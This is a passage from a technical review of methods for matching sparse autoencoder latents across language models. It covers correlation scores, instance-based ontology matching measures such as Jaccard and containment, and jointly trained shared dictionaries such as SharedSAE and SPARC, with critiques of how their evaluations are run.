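Correlation compares latents one pair at a time. Lan and colleagues also tested whether the paired latents have similar relations to each other in the two models. If A's latents for "happy" and "sad" have similar decoder directions, for example, the directions of their partners in B might be similar too. They measured distances between directions only within each model, which avoids comparing directions across models.

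They put the decoder directions of A's latents in the rows of one table and those of their partners in the same rows of another. Then they computed two scores:

- **SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) discards the axes along which each table varies least. It then finds weighted sums of A's columns and of B's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows, and averages the strongest correlations.
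- **RSA** (representational similarity analysis) computes the distance between every two rows within each table and takes the rank correlation of the two lists of distances.

Rotating either model's axes changes neither score. SVCCA is more lenient, as it can stretch some axes and shrink others to improve the fit. That may be why it gave much higher scores:

| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
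|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 2 and 3 | About 10% | 0.35 | Not given |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 | Not given |

For both Gemma comparisons, random pairings of the same latents had an SVCCA score of about 0.01 and an RSA score below 0.001. Lan and colleagues compared most layers of the smaller models and found that the middle layers were the most similar. Layers 2 and 3 of the six in Pythia-70m were closest to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve in Pythia-160m. Pairs that included layer 0 never scored significantly higher than random pairings, but almost all other layer pairs did.

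These scores cover only the pairs left after several filters. Lan and colleagues dropped latents with a punctuation mark, space, line break or padding token among their five strongest examples. They kept a pair only if the two latents shared a top token, and usually only if their correlation was at least 0.1. Finally, they removed cases where several latents had the same partner. When they compared layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, 3,553 of 16,384 latents (22%) remained.

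Punctuation latents are hard to match reliably because a model often gathers information about a sentence at its punctuation. A latent that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, and one that fires on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food, but they look alike when compared by their top tokens. In a test with two SAEs on the same one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect, so the gain did not come just from having fewer latents.

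But the filters also remove likely failures before scoring, such as pairs with no top token in common, which would count against a claim of similarity. The test isn't circular, since the filters use tokens and correlations while the scores use decoder directions, and the random pairings come from the same selected latents. It supports only a narrower claim, that latents with a recognisable counterpart are arranged similarly to their counterparts. It provides no evidence about the other 70 to 90% of latents, which might be unique to one model, wrongly paired, or well matched but attached to punctuation. In ontology matching, a program that left out most of the entities would lose recall, but SVCCA doesn't penalise leaving out latents.

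The cut-off of 0.1 also excludes little. In Wang and colleagues' study, a mean best correlation approaching 0.2 was compatible with a random SAE. Correlation is a poor guide to the geometry as well. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with a mean correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights, except for its word embeddings, and compared them with SAEs on the real model. Both scores were very low, and only 1% of the pairs survived the filters. This suggests that shared text alone doesn't produce the similarity. However, they trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones. Even between real models, only 2 to 4% of pairs survived when the SAEs were trained this way, so the 1% should be compared with that figure rather than with 20%. Comparing two randomised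 networks would also have tested the text's contribution more directly.

Lan and colleagues then compared groups of latents, each related to one subject. They used GPT-4 to list keywords for categories such as emotions and countries, and selected latents with these words among their top tokens. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 emotion latents, 0.72 for 32 country latents and 0.50 for 46 nature latents. Shuffling the pairs within each group gave scores of 0.12 to 0.15. Between the two Gemma models, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, and the score for countries was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

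RSA was again lower, at 0.46 for emotions and 0.10 for countries in the Pythia models. The groups are small, and many of their latents may just detect particular words. For example, "Pain" was a top token for four of the 24 emotion latents in each model. Two models that learn similar embeddings for common words could produce this result without sharing more abstract features.

### When correlation misleads

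Rare latents can match by accident. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. Suppose 1,000 of B's latents also fire exactly twice, at equal strength and at random positions. There is then about a 16% chance that at least one of them fires on the same token as A's latent, and sharing one of two tokens gives a correlation of 0.5. Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens and found similar SVCCA scores. Their overall result therefore probably doesn't depend on accidental matches, but individual pairs might. Ognev and colleagues require at least ten firings from both latents before they accept a pair.

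Small samples can also make models look more different than they are. Ognev and colleagues classified the latents of a shared dictionary by which models used them on at least 0.1% of tokens. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed specific to a single model. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, while 497 were shared and 593 fell below the threshold in every model.

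Some of the disagreement between models about rare concepts may be real. Bangachev and colleagues sorted English words by frequency and compared each word's nearest neighbours in different models' embeddings. The models agreed less about rarer words, with the drop in agreement roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Estimation error normally shrinks with more data in the same way, which suggests that models have noisier representations of words they have seldom seen. The study compared whole embeddings rather than latents, but it gives a reason to expect lower correlations for rare latents even with unlimited test text.

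More text doesn't help when two properties always occur together in the corpus. If all the French text is recipes and all the recipes are in French, a latent for French and a latent for cooking can have a correlation of 1, and no statistic computed from those activations can separate them.

The choice of corpus also changes the average score. When Wang and colleagues switched from general web text to GitHub code, the mean correlation between Pythia and Mamba rose from 0.681 to 0.745. Lan and colleagues found similar results with two corpora, but both were mostly web text. Text chosen to separate the likely alternatives would be a better check on a particular pair. A few pages of French news and English recipes would be enough to expose the false match.

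## Instance-based ontology matching and what it adds to correlation

Pearson correlation is symmetric, so it can't show that one latent is broader than another. Ontology matchers can find such relations with cruder data by comparing the concepts' extensions, which are the lists of things that fall under each concept. If a class in one retailer's catalogue contains the same products as a class in another's, the two classes probably mean the same thing, whatever their names. If the second class contains all the products in the first and some others, the first is probably narrower.

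This is instance-based matching. A latent's extension is the set of positions in the shared text where it fires.

### Books indexed twice

*An Empirical Study of Instance-Based Ontology Matching* (Isaac, van der Meij and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea at the National Library of the Netherlands. The library wanted to link two subject vocabularies, the GTT with 35,000 terms and the Brinkman thesaurus with more than 5,000, which it used for different collections. Librarians had used both vocabularies to index the 243,886 books that belonged to both collections, and these books served as the shared instances.

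The study compared five ways to score a pair of concepts S and T. In the first three, |S| is the number of books under S, |S ∩ T| the number under both concepts, |S ∪ T| the number under at least one, and N the total number of books:

Jaccard = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Corrected Jaccard = √(|S ∩ T| × (|S ∩ T| − 0.8)) / |S ∪ T|

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) = log₂(N × |S ∩ T| / (|S| × |T|))

PMI compares the overlap with what chance would produce, and each extra point means twice as much overlap relative to chance. The fourth measure, the log-likelihood ratio, compares two explanations of the counts. One uses separate rates of S for books with T and books without T, and the other uses a single rate for all books. The score is twice the difference in log-likelihood, so it grows with both the amount of evidence and the strength of the association. The fifth, information gain, is supposed to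 measure how much knowing one concept reduces uncertainty about the other.

The corrected Jaccard score lowers the scores of concepts that share few books. Under plain Jaccard, two concepts with identical sets of books score 1, whether they share one book or 100. A single shared book is weak evidence, since a librarian may have made a mistake or the book may cover two subjects. The corrected score is 0.45 for one book and 0.996 for 100. Isaac and colleagues wanted a single shared book to count like a 20% overlap between large concepts, but the formula as printed doesn't do that. They also tried a blunter remedy, requiring at least ten books per concept.

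To evaluate the rankings, the researchers sampled pairs from each one, taking the top 100, then every tenth pair down to rank 1,000 and every hundredth down to rank 10,000. They counted pairs with identical names as correct. Three Dutch speakers judged the remaining 1,600 as equivalent, broader, narrower, related or unlinked. Nobody had a complete list of correct pairs, so the researchers estimated recall from the 2,895 pairs with identical names.

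The choice of measure mattered a lot. The top 10,000 pairs by PMI and by log-likelihood ratio had only 10% in common. When only equivalences counted as correct, the two Jaccard scores had the highest precision and recall at almost every depth. The corrected Jaccard score did best, with precision above 90% for the first 1,000 pairs and above 70% at an estimated recall of 70%. The log-likelihood ratio did slightly better when related terms also counted, which makes sense because it measures evidence of any association. Information gain did worst, possibly because its formula, as printed, gives high scores both to pairs that barely overlap and to pairs that overlap fully.

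The ten-book minimum raised the precision of the plain Jaccard score but lowered recall from about the 5,000th pair onwards. Also counting a narrower term's books under its broader term didn't help. Almost 20,000 GTT terms have no broader term, and some links in the two thesauri connect a part to a whole, such as "Gospel according to Luke" to "Bible".

The reported precision is probably slightly too high, because pairs with identical names were accepted without a check. The recall estimate is even less reliable, because it doesn't directly measure recall for equivalent concepts with different names, which are the ones a library most needs help with.

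### The station latents as four counts

Suppose that the shared text has 1,000,000 aligned positions, and that the latents in the station example are now less tidy. A's station latent fires on 1,000 positions, B's railway latent on 600 and B's metro latent on 400. The station latent fires together with the railway latent on 570 positions and with the metro latent on 380. For the first pair, this gives four counts:

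| | Railway latent fires | Railway latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station latent fires | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |
| Station latent silent | 30 | 998,970 | 999,000 |
| Total | 600 | 999,400 | 1,000,000 |

All of the library measures depend only on these counts. The table below adds a third pair for contrast, two latents that fire on the same two positions and nowhere else:

| Measure | Station and railway | Station and metro | Same two positions |
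|---|---|---|---|
| Share of B's firings inside A's | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of A's firings inside B's | 57% | 38% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Corrected Jaccard | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| PMI | 9.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 8,050 | 5,260 | 56 |
| Pearson correlation of firing (0 or 1) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1 |

A Jaccard score of 0.55 suggests a mediocre match but doesn't show whether nearly all of one latent's firings fall within the other's. Two latents that fire 800 times each and share 570 positions would also score 0.55, but only 71% of each one's firings would fall within the other's. The top two rows show that nearly all of the railway latent's firings fall within the station latent's, while many of the station latent's fall outside the railway latent's. The same is true of the metro latent. A matcher that discarded the metro latent for its Jaccard score of 0.37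 would therefore miss a correct "more general than" correspondence.

These shares, or containments, need a comparison with chance. A latent that fires on 95% of all positions will contain about 95% of any other latent's firings by chance. The station latent fires on only 0.1% of positions, so containing 95% of the railway latent's firings is 950 times the share expected by chance. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, so it is the same for both station pairs.

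The third pair has the highest scores on every measure except the log-likelihood ratio. Even the corrected Jaccard score ranks it above the stations, so the library's correction would be too weak here. The coincidence suggests some connection, since two random pairs of positions would be identical only about once in 500 billion tries, but it is very poor evidence of equivalence. If the latents' true Jaccard score over unlimited text were 0.5, they would have a 25% chance of agreeing on both of the first two positions. A 95% lower bound on the true score is only 0.22. For the station and railway latents, similar reasoning gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.58, if positions are independent. Ranking pairs by the lower bound would therefore put these two pairs in the right order.

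Researchers have already used several of these measures on latents, mostly within one model. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed containment in both directions between latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. When a layer-2 latent for mentions of Estonia fired, for instance, a layer-1 latent for places in the Baltic region also fired at least 99.9% of the time. Small counts were a serious problem because, between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million.

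*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Jaccard scores to compare two kinds of SAE on one layer of Pythia-70M. It counts a latent as novel if its best score is below 0.1, but notes that rare latents often score this low by chance, so it compares the scores with a baseline that accounts for rarity. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) comes closer to ontology matching. For each latent in models of single cells, it compares the 20 genes that activate the latent most with the genes listed under terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard inventory of gene functions. It uses Fisher's exact test to find the probability of an overlap at least that large arising by chance, then corrects for the number of tests. Matching two dictionaries would need such a correction even more, because a cut-off of p < 0.001 would let through about 268,000 of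 268 million pairs of unrelated latents.

It is less clear that matching latents requires the Jaccard score itself. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the latents of a Gemma-2-2B SAE by five measures of co-occurrence. The phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of firing coded as 0 or 1, produced the groups that best matched the geometry of the decoder directions. This doesn't contradict the library result, which was tested against human judgement. For two sparse latents that fire equally often, a correlation of φ implies a Jaccard score of about φ/(2 − φ), so both measures rank such pairs in the same order. Instance-based matching adds to correlation mainly by measuring containment and keeping track of the number of firings.

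### Classifiers in place of shared instances

Few collections have hundreds of thousands of items classified twice. *Instance-Based Ontology Matching by Instance Enrichment* (Schopman, Wang and colleagues, 2012) presents the need for items classified twice as a limitation of the method. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative provides test ontologies about conferences in six versions, which differ in how many instances the ontologies share.

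Doan, Madhavan and colleagues (2002), in *Learning to Map between Ontologies on the Semantic Web*, dealt with the problem by machine learning. Their system, GLUE, fills in the four counts for concepts A and B as follows:

1. Train a classifier for A, using the first ontology's instances of A as positive examples and its other instances as negative ones.
2. Apply it to all instances in the second ontology, where membership of B is already known.
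3. Do the same in the other direction, with a classifier for B.
4. Add up the counts from both sides and compute any similarity measure from them.

Suppose an American and an Australian university each list 200 people, with nobody on both lists. The American list includes 20 associate professors, and the Australian list includes 30 senior lecturers. The classifier for associate professors accepts 24 of the senior lecturers and 6 other Australians. The classifier for senior lecturers accepts 16 of the associate professors and 4 other Americans. The estimated overlap is therefore 24 + 16 = 40 people. Another 10 people count only as associate professors (6 Australians and 4 Americans) and 10 only as senior lecturers, so the Jaccard score is 40/60, or 0.67.

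GLUE's main classifier used word frequencies in each instance's text. A second used the names of the categories above the instance, and a third step adjusted the matches to fit the two hierarchies. On two pairs of university course catalogues and one pair of company directories, the full system found 66 to 97% of the matches that Doan and colleagues had made by hand. The word-frequency classifier alone found 52 to 83%. Typical categories at the bottom of the hierarchies had only 30 to 90 instances. However, GLUE proposed a match for every category, including Cornell's School of Hotel Administration, which has no counterpart at the University of Washington. The accuracy figures exclude this kind of error because they cover only categories with a match.

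GLUE can also use containment. Its "most specific parent" measure selects the smallest concept in the other ontology that contains nearly all of a given concept's instances. Suppose A also has a general transport latent that fires on 5,000 positions and contains 98% of the railway latent's firings. The firings shared with the railway latent make up only 12% of the transport latent's total but 57% of the station latent's, so the measure selects the station latent as the parent.

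The counterpart for latents would be a classifier that reads the input and predicts whether a given latent would fire. This is of little use when both models can read the same text, because running them gives the actual firings. It could help if one model read only Finnish and the other only Korean. A multilingual classifier could learn from Finnish passages where the Finnish model's latent fires and then label the Korean passages. For a text model and an image model, captioned photographs would supply shared instances, as in Bangachev and colleagues' experiment. Without captions, the classifier would need some other common description of words and pictures.

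This use of GLUE is an analogy that has not yet been tested on latents, and the rarity of latent firings would make it harder. If a latent fires on 1,000 positions in a million, a classifier that wrongly accepts just 0.1% of the other positions produces 999 false firings, about as many as the true ones. University departments make up much larger shares of their catalogues. The classifier could also learn the topic of a passage and miss what the latent responds to within it.

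Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, offers another way to link models of cells. Her method compares cells where a latent is strongly active with cells where it is inactive, finds the genes whose predicted activity differs, and looks up the matching Gene Ontology terms. She applied it to latents from two models, multiDGD and Geneformer. Latents annotated this way have extensions made of genes or terms, which one could compare even if the two models had processed different cells.

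### Graded firing and neighbouring tokens

A latent's extension depends on the cut-off for firing, which has no standard value. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as firing at 20% of its maximum activation, Li and colleagues count any activation above 1, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counts any nonzero value. Lowering the cut-off for A's latent enlarges its extension, which can raise but not lower the share of B's firings that it contains. A claim that one latent is broader than another should therefore hold at several cut-offs.

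Absorption is a problem at any cut-off. If B's station latent doesn't fire on "King's Cross" because a more specific latent fires instead, it shares no positions with A's latent for King's Cross. The two then look unrelated in the counts, although every mention of King's Cross is a mention of a station. Grandien and colleagues also found a partial form in SAEs trained on images, where a general latent still fires, but more weakly as the specific latent fires more strongly. A high cut-off would count that weak firing as no firing, which has the same effect as full absorption.

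Counts can't always distinguish absorption from splitting either. In the formal models of Suvorikova and colleagues, the narrower latents keep the broad latent's decoder direction after splitting, whereas an absorbing latent has a different one. In both cases, the resulting latents fire only inside the original broad latent's extension, so containment looks the same. Telling them apart requires the decoder directions or activation strengths.

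The significance corrections assume that instances are independent. This is roughly true of books but not of neighbouring tokens, because latents often stay active over runs of adjacent tokens, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) documents. If the station and railway latents fire together in runs of five tokens, their 570 shared positions are only 114 separate events, and the range for their Jaccard score widens from 0.52–0.58 to roughly 0.49–0.62. The two latents with two shared positions may share only one event, such as an unusual name split into two tokens.

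Counting runs instead of positions would help, but a latent whose activation is near the cut-off can fall below it for one token, which splits one run into two. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* therefore also measures runs with single-token gaps filled in. Larger units lose detail, as when Li and colleagues counted latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. That suits a search for broad subject areas, but it would pair a station latent with one for timetables. For matching, it is probably better to keep the position as the instance and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents.

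## Training one feature dictionary for several models

Correlations and overlap counts both compare separately trained dictionaries, so differences between two training runs can look like differences between two models. The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent should then stand for the same feature in every model, with no need to match features afterwards.

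Each latent in a shared dictionary has a separate encoder row and decoder direction for each model, because the models have different activation spaces. Only the latent's index is shared. A dictionary for four models therefore has about as many parameters as four separate SAEs, but each latent needs only one written description instead of four. That description is accurate for every model only if the latent represents the same feature in each. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee this, so the training has to encourage it.

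### One model encodes and all decode

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three image models: DinoV2, which learned from images alone, SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and ViT, a classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one model at random, say DinoV2, and run its encoder on a batch of its activations, keeping only the highest-scoring latents.
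2. Pass the result to all three decoders, which reconstruct each model's activations on the same images.
3. Add up the three errors and update DinoV2's encoder and decoder.

Suppose latent 40's decoder direction in SigLIP represents dog faces. DinoV2's encoder can then lower the total error by activating latent 40 on dog faces, but activating it on something else raises the error.

After training, each encoder selects its latents independently. Thasarathan and colleagues first measured whether a latent fires equally often in all three models, and more than 1,000 latents had the maximum score. However, a latent would also get that score if it fired on 1,000 image patches in each model and none of the patches were the same. Their second, stricter measure is the share of a latent's firings in one model on which it also fires in the other two. The averages were 27% for DinoV2, 33% for ViT and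 34% for SigLIP, though the hundred or so most important latents reached 50 to 80%.

Thasarathan and colleagues also looked for the shared latents in SAEs trained on each model separately, by comparing decoder directions within that model. They found a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for 38% of the latents in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But their baseline was random vectors, and two SAEs trained separately on the same model would also differ in many of their latents.

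### Selecting latents jointly

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the models to use the same latents for each input. It adds up the scores that all the models' encoders give each latent and selects the k latents with the highest totals. Each model then uses exactly these latents, with its own activation strengths. The training loss also includes a cross-reconstruction term, which measures the error from decoding one model's latents into another model's activations.

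Researchers trained a shared dictionary of 8,192 latents on captioned photographs, using DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders. To test whether a latent means the same thing in two encoders, they took the 50 images that activated it most strongly in each, counted the human labels on those images and computed a Jaccard score from the counts. The average score was 0.80 with both joint selection and cross-reconstruction, 0.73 with joint selection alone, 0.26 with cross-reconstruction alone and 0.17 with neither. A universal sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 0.22.

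Joint selection therefore accounts for most of the gain, but it also affects the measurement. A latent can fire only on images for which the joint rule selected it. If there are 60 such images, any two encoders' top 50 must share at least 40, even if the activation strengths are random. A typical latent is selected on roughly 900 of about 110,000 test images, so overlap isn't usually forced, but every encoder's top images for that latent still come from the same 900.

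### SharedSAE

With joint selection, a model with large activations can dominate the totals, and studying one model requires running all of them. In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues addressed both problems with SharedSAE. They trained it on the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using 4 million aligned text positions. SharedSAE has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

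Let a_m be the list of scores that model m's encoder gives to the latents, with negative scores set to zero. A set I of latents is then selected by one of two rules, each used in half of the training steps on average:

Joint: I = TopK(Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖), summed over all models

Solo: I = TopK(a_u), for one randomly chosen model u

Every model keeps its own scores for the latents in I, without the division, and sets the rest to zero.

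The division keeps a model with large scores from dominating the selection. Suppose the rule selects one of three latents, and the scores are (3, 4, 0) in model A and (300, 0, 400) in model B. The plain sum is (303, 4, 400), which selects latent 3 even though its score in A is zero. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). These add up to (1.2, 0.8, 0.8), so the rule selects latent 1, the only one with a positive score in both models. The typical activation lengths of the four models in this study differ by three orders of magnitude, and the division reduced Gemma-3's share of the total score from 93% to 25%, equal to that of each other model.

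The solo rule, which Ognev and colleagues call model dropout, trains each encoder to select useful latents by itself. When Gemma-3's encoder selected latents alone, the dictionary explained 73% of the variance in Gemma-3's activations, compared with 16% in an early version without the rule.

The loss combines two kinds of error:

L = mean of e(x_m, x̂_m) over models + mean of e(x_n, x̂_m→n) over pairs of different models

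e(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Here x̂_m is model m's reconstruction from its own latents, and x̂_m→n is model n's reconstruction from model m's latents, after rescaling them to n's typical strength for that input. A small extra term revives unused latents. Removing the cross-reconstruction errors from the loss barely changed how well each model reconstructed itself, but it lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70.

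The cost of sharing is small. This table gives the share of variance explained on held-out text when each encoder selects alone, with SAEs trained for one model each in the top row:

| | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 |
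| SPARC | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 |

Ognev and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with the reconstruction and measured how well the model then predicted the next word. On their scale, 1 means prediction is as good as with the original activations, and 0 means it is as bad as with a constant average activation. SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the dedicated SAEs scored 0.963.

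### Why the models have to select alone

Joint selection forces the same latents to fire in both models, so agreement measured under it is weak evidence that the models are similar. In the example with three latents, the joint rule activates latent 1 in both models, but model A's encoder alone would select latent 2 and model B's would select latent 3.

The joint rule also inflates correlations. Suppose it selects a latent at 1% of positions, where the latent's strength in each model averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the strengths in the two models are unrelated at those positions, the correlation over all positions is about 0.80, because the latent is zero in both models at the other 99%.

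Ognev and colleagues therefore measured the correlations under both rules. The table shows the median over latents:

| | Joint selection | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | Not applicable | 0.00 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched post hoc | Not applicable | 0.43 |

SPARC is ahead under joint selection and far behind when each model selects alone. SharedSAE's 0.79 is 1.8 times the post-hoc figure, even though the post-hoc method could choose the best partner for every latent and use the same partner repeatedly. (The 0.45 given earlier for post-hoc matching comes from a smaller sample.)

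SPARC's median correlation of zero exaggerates the difference between the methods. When each model's encoder selected latents independently, Gemma-3's used 7,719 of SPARC's latents and OLMo-2's used 31,097. Pairs that include Gemma-3 are therefore compared only on frequently used latents, where the median correlation is 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs include many thousands of rarely used latents that don't agree between models, which bring the overall median down to zero. The methods were also trained for different lengths of time. The SPARC dictionary behind these correlations was trained for 8 passes through the data and the universal SAE for 32, while SharedSAE was trained until it stopped improving, after about 60.

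Comparing equal numbers of frequently used latents is fairer on the first point, but not on the second. For each latent, Ognev and colleagues counted how many of its 50 strongest positions were the same in two models. The medians were 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for the universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for post-hoc matching. SharedSAE is still ahead, but the universal SAE is now close.

The correlation of 0.79 between different models is slightly above the 0.77 between two separate SAEs on the same Qwen3 model, so much of the disagreement in post-hoc matching probably comes from the dictionaries rather than the models. SharedSAE's median was 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data.

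### Whether one description fits every model

A shared dictionary works in practice if a description written once is right for all the models. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe each one from its strongest examples, and scored the descriptions on separate text. One score, clarity, measures how well the description identifies the latent and has a maximum of 1.

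About 17% of the latents had a shared description with a clarity of at least 0.9 in at least one model. These descriptions had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models, so most of their quality carried over to the other models. The average is somewhat inflated because it includes the model in which a description passed the threshold. Descriptions of the dedicated SAEs' latents also rarely reached 0.9, so the low pass rate isn't specific to sharing.

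In another test, a labeller described each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's examples, without seeing the other descriptions. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the latents. But most of the 90 came from a pool selected partly for high correlation between models, so this rate is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

A latent's effect on the output was less consistent between models, in line with the mixed steering results described earlier. Scores for the strength of this effect had an average correlation of 0.48.

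### Attaching a new model

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the existing encoders and decoders and train only a new pair. In half the training steps, the original models jointly select the latents, which keeps the new encoder consistent with the latents' existing meanings. In the other half, only the new encoder selects them.

They left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the missing one. Attaching each model took less than an hour on one GPU. When they selected features without the other models, the attached models reached 97 to 98% of the variance explained by a dedicated SAE with a similar training budget. Their correlations with the original models were as high as after joint training. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different kind of attention, and for the instruction-tuned version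 of Llama-3.2-1B.

This is better evidence of shared features than the results for the original four models, because the attached model had no influence on which latents the dictionary contains. It isn't conclusive, since the new encoder still learns from the other models' selections. If the difference between railway and metro stations can be read from a model's activations, training can produce an encoder row that detects it, even if the model doesn't use it. Attaching a model with random weights would show how much an encoder can achieve this way.

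### A shared space before the dictionary

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first map all the models' activations into one dense space of 3,072 dimensions, then train an ordinary SAE there. Each model has a linear adapter into the space and another out of it, with small networks between them that all models share. Training aims for accurate reconstruction within and between models, and brings the points that different models produce for the same text closer together. To add a model, they train its two adapters so that its points land near the average of the existing models' points.

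Kim and colleagues built the space from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, and trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 latents on all four. The SAE received no information about which model a point came from. On the same text, two models' sets of 32 active latents had an average Jaccard score of 0.59 to 0.61, or about 24 latents in common. Random sets would score about 0.001. OLMo-2-7B, which they attached later and did not use to train the SAE, scored 0.60 to 0.61.

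This method doesn't select latents jointly, so its scores don't have SPARC's problem. They do depend on the adapters, because nearby points activate similar latents in any SAE. OLMo's score mostly confirms that its adapter learned to produce outputs close to their targets.

The loss of fidelity is larger than in SharedSAE. Replacing activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for SAEs trained on each model alone. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94 to 99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but they count a model with the activation deleted as zero, and that model performs so badly that even a weak reconstruction can score high.

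Before building the space, they also screened the candidates for models that were likely to work. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and a Llama model and checked whether the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates. It succeeded less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, so they dropped those five. SharedSAE worked with the smaller Gemma-3-1B, so a model that fails this screen may still have features in common with the rest.

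### Mapping a model onto a labelled atlas

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) start from a dictionary that already has descriptions. This "concept atlas" is a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. To connect a new model, they run both models on 500,000 texts and record each unit's strongest activation in each text, so they don't have to align tokens. They then fit a matrix T that expresses each of the new model's units as a mixture of atlas latents. The best method, orthogonal Procrustes, requires the rows of T to be perpendicular and have length 1, so no two units can receive the same mixture.

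To find where the new model represents chess, a user selects the atlas latents described as chess-related and compares them with every row of T. The similarities show which units respond to chess, and the full set of similarities forms a direction for steering.

Puri and colleagues tested retrieval on 454 neurons with reliable descriptions in a Llama model. They wrote texts to fit each description, turned the texts' average atlas activations into a query and ranked the neurons. The right neuron was nearly always first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.25 when ranking by plain correlation. These queries combined many atlas latents, and the correspondence for single latents was looser, though still well above chance. When a query contained a single latent, the translated direction recovered the texts that activate that latent with an average precision of 0.36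 to 0.49, compared with 0.05 by chance.

Ognev and colleagues also tried attaching models to SharedSAE with a similar linear alignment. For Gemma-3, this reached 69% of a dedicated SAE's explained variance, compared with 98% when they trained a new encoder and decoder. The advantage of linear alignment is that it needs no SAE training.

### The comparison with a reference ontology

Ontology matchers can also connect two inventories through a third. If two hospitals link their vocabularies to the same medical ontology, a program can combine the two alignments to match the hospitals' terms. Connecting ten inventories this way takes ten alignments, instead of the 45 needed to align every pair. Atlas-Alignment does the same with an SAE as the reference. SharedSAE is more like building a new reference ontology from the inventories themselves. This is an analogy, but it suggests some problems to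 look for.

Combining two models' alignments to the atlas can lose the relation between their units. Suppose the atlas has a latent for stations, model A has a unit for railway stations and model B has one for metro stations. Both units are narrower than the atlas latent, but this doesn't determine how they relate to each other. A method that records only "closest to the station latent" would wrongly equate them. Errors also accumulate, so if each alignment is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. And if the atlas has no latent for a concept that two models share, it can't be used to match their units for that concept.

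A shared dictionary avoids the first problem by applying the same level of detail to every model. If it has separate railway and metro latents, and A's encoder selects the right one by itself, then A's activations contain the distinction. Unlike with separate dictionaries, a difference in dictionary size can't explain why one model seems to lack it.

### What joint training can hide

Training a shared dictionary disfavours features that only one model has. In SharedSAE, a latent with a normalised score of 0.3 in one model and zero in the other three ranks below a latent with 0.1 in all four. Cross-reconstruction also penalises these features, because every decoder direction has length 1. When model A's latents are decoded into model B, a latent for a feature that B lacks still adds a nonzero vector to B's reconstruction.

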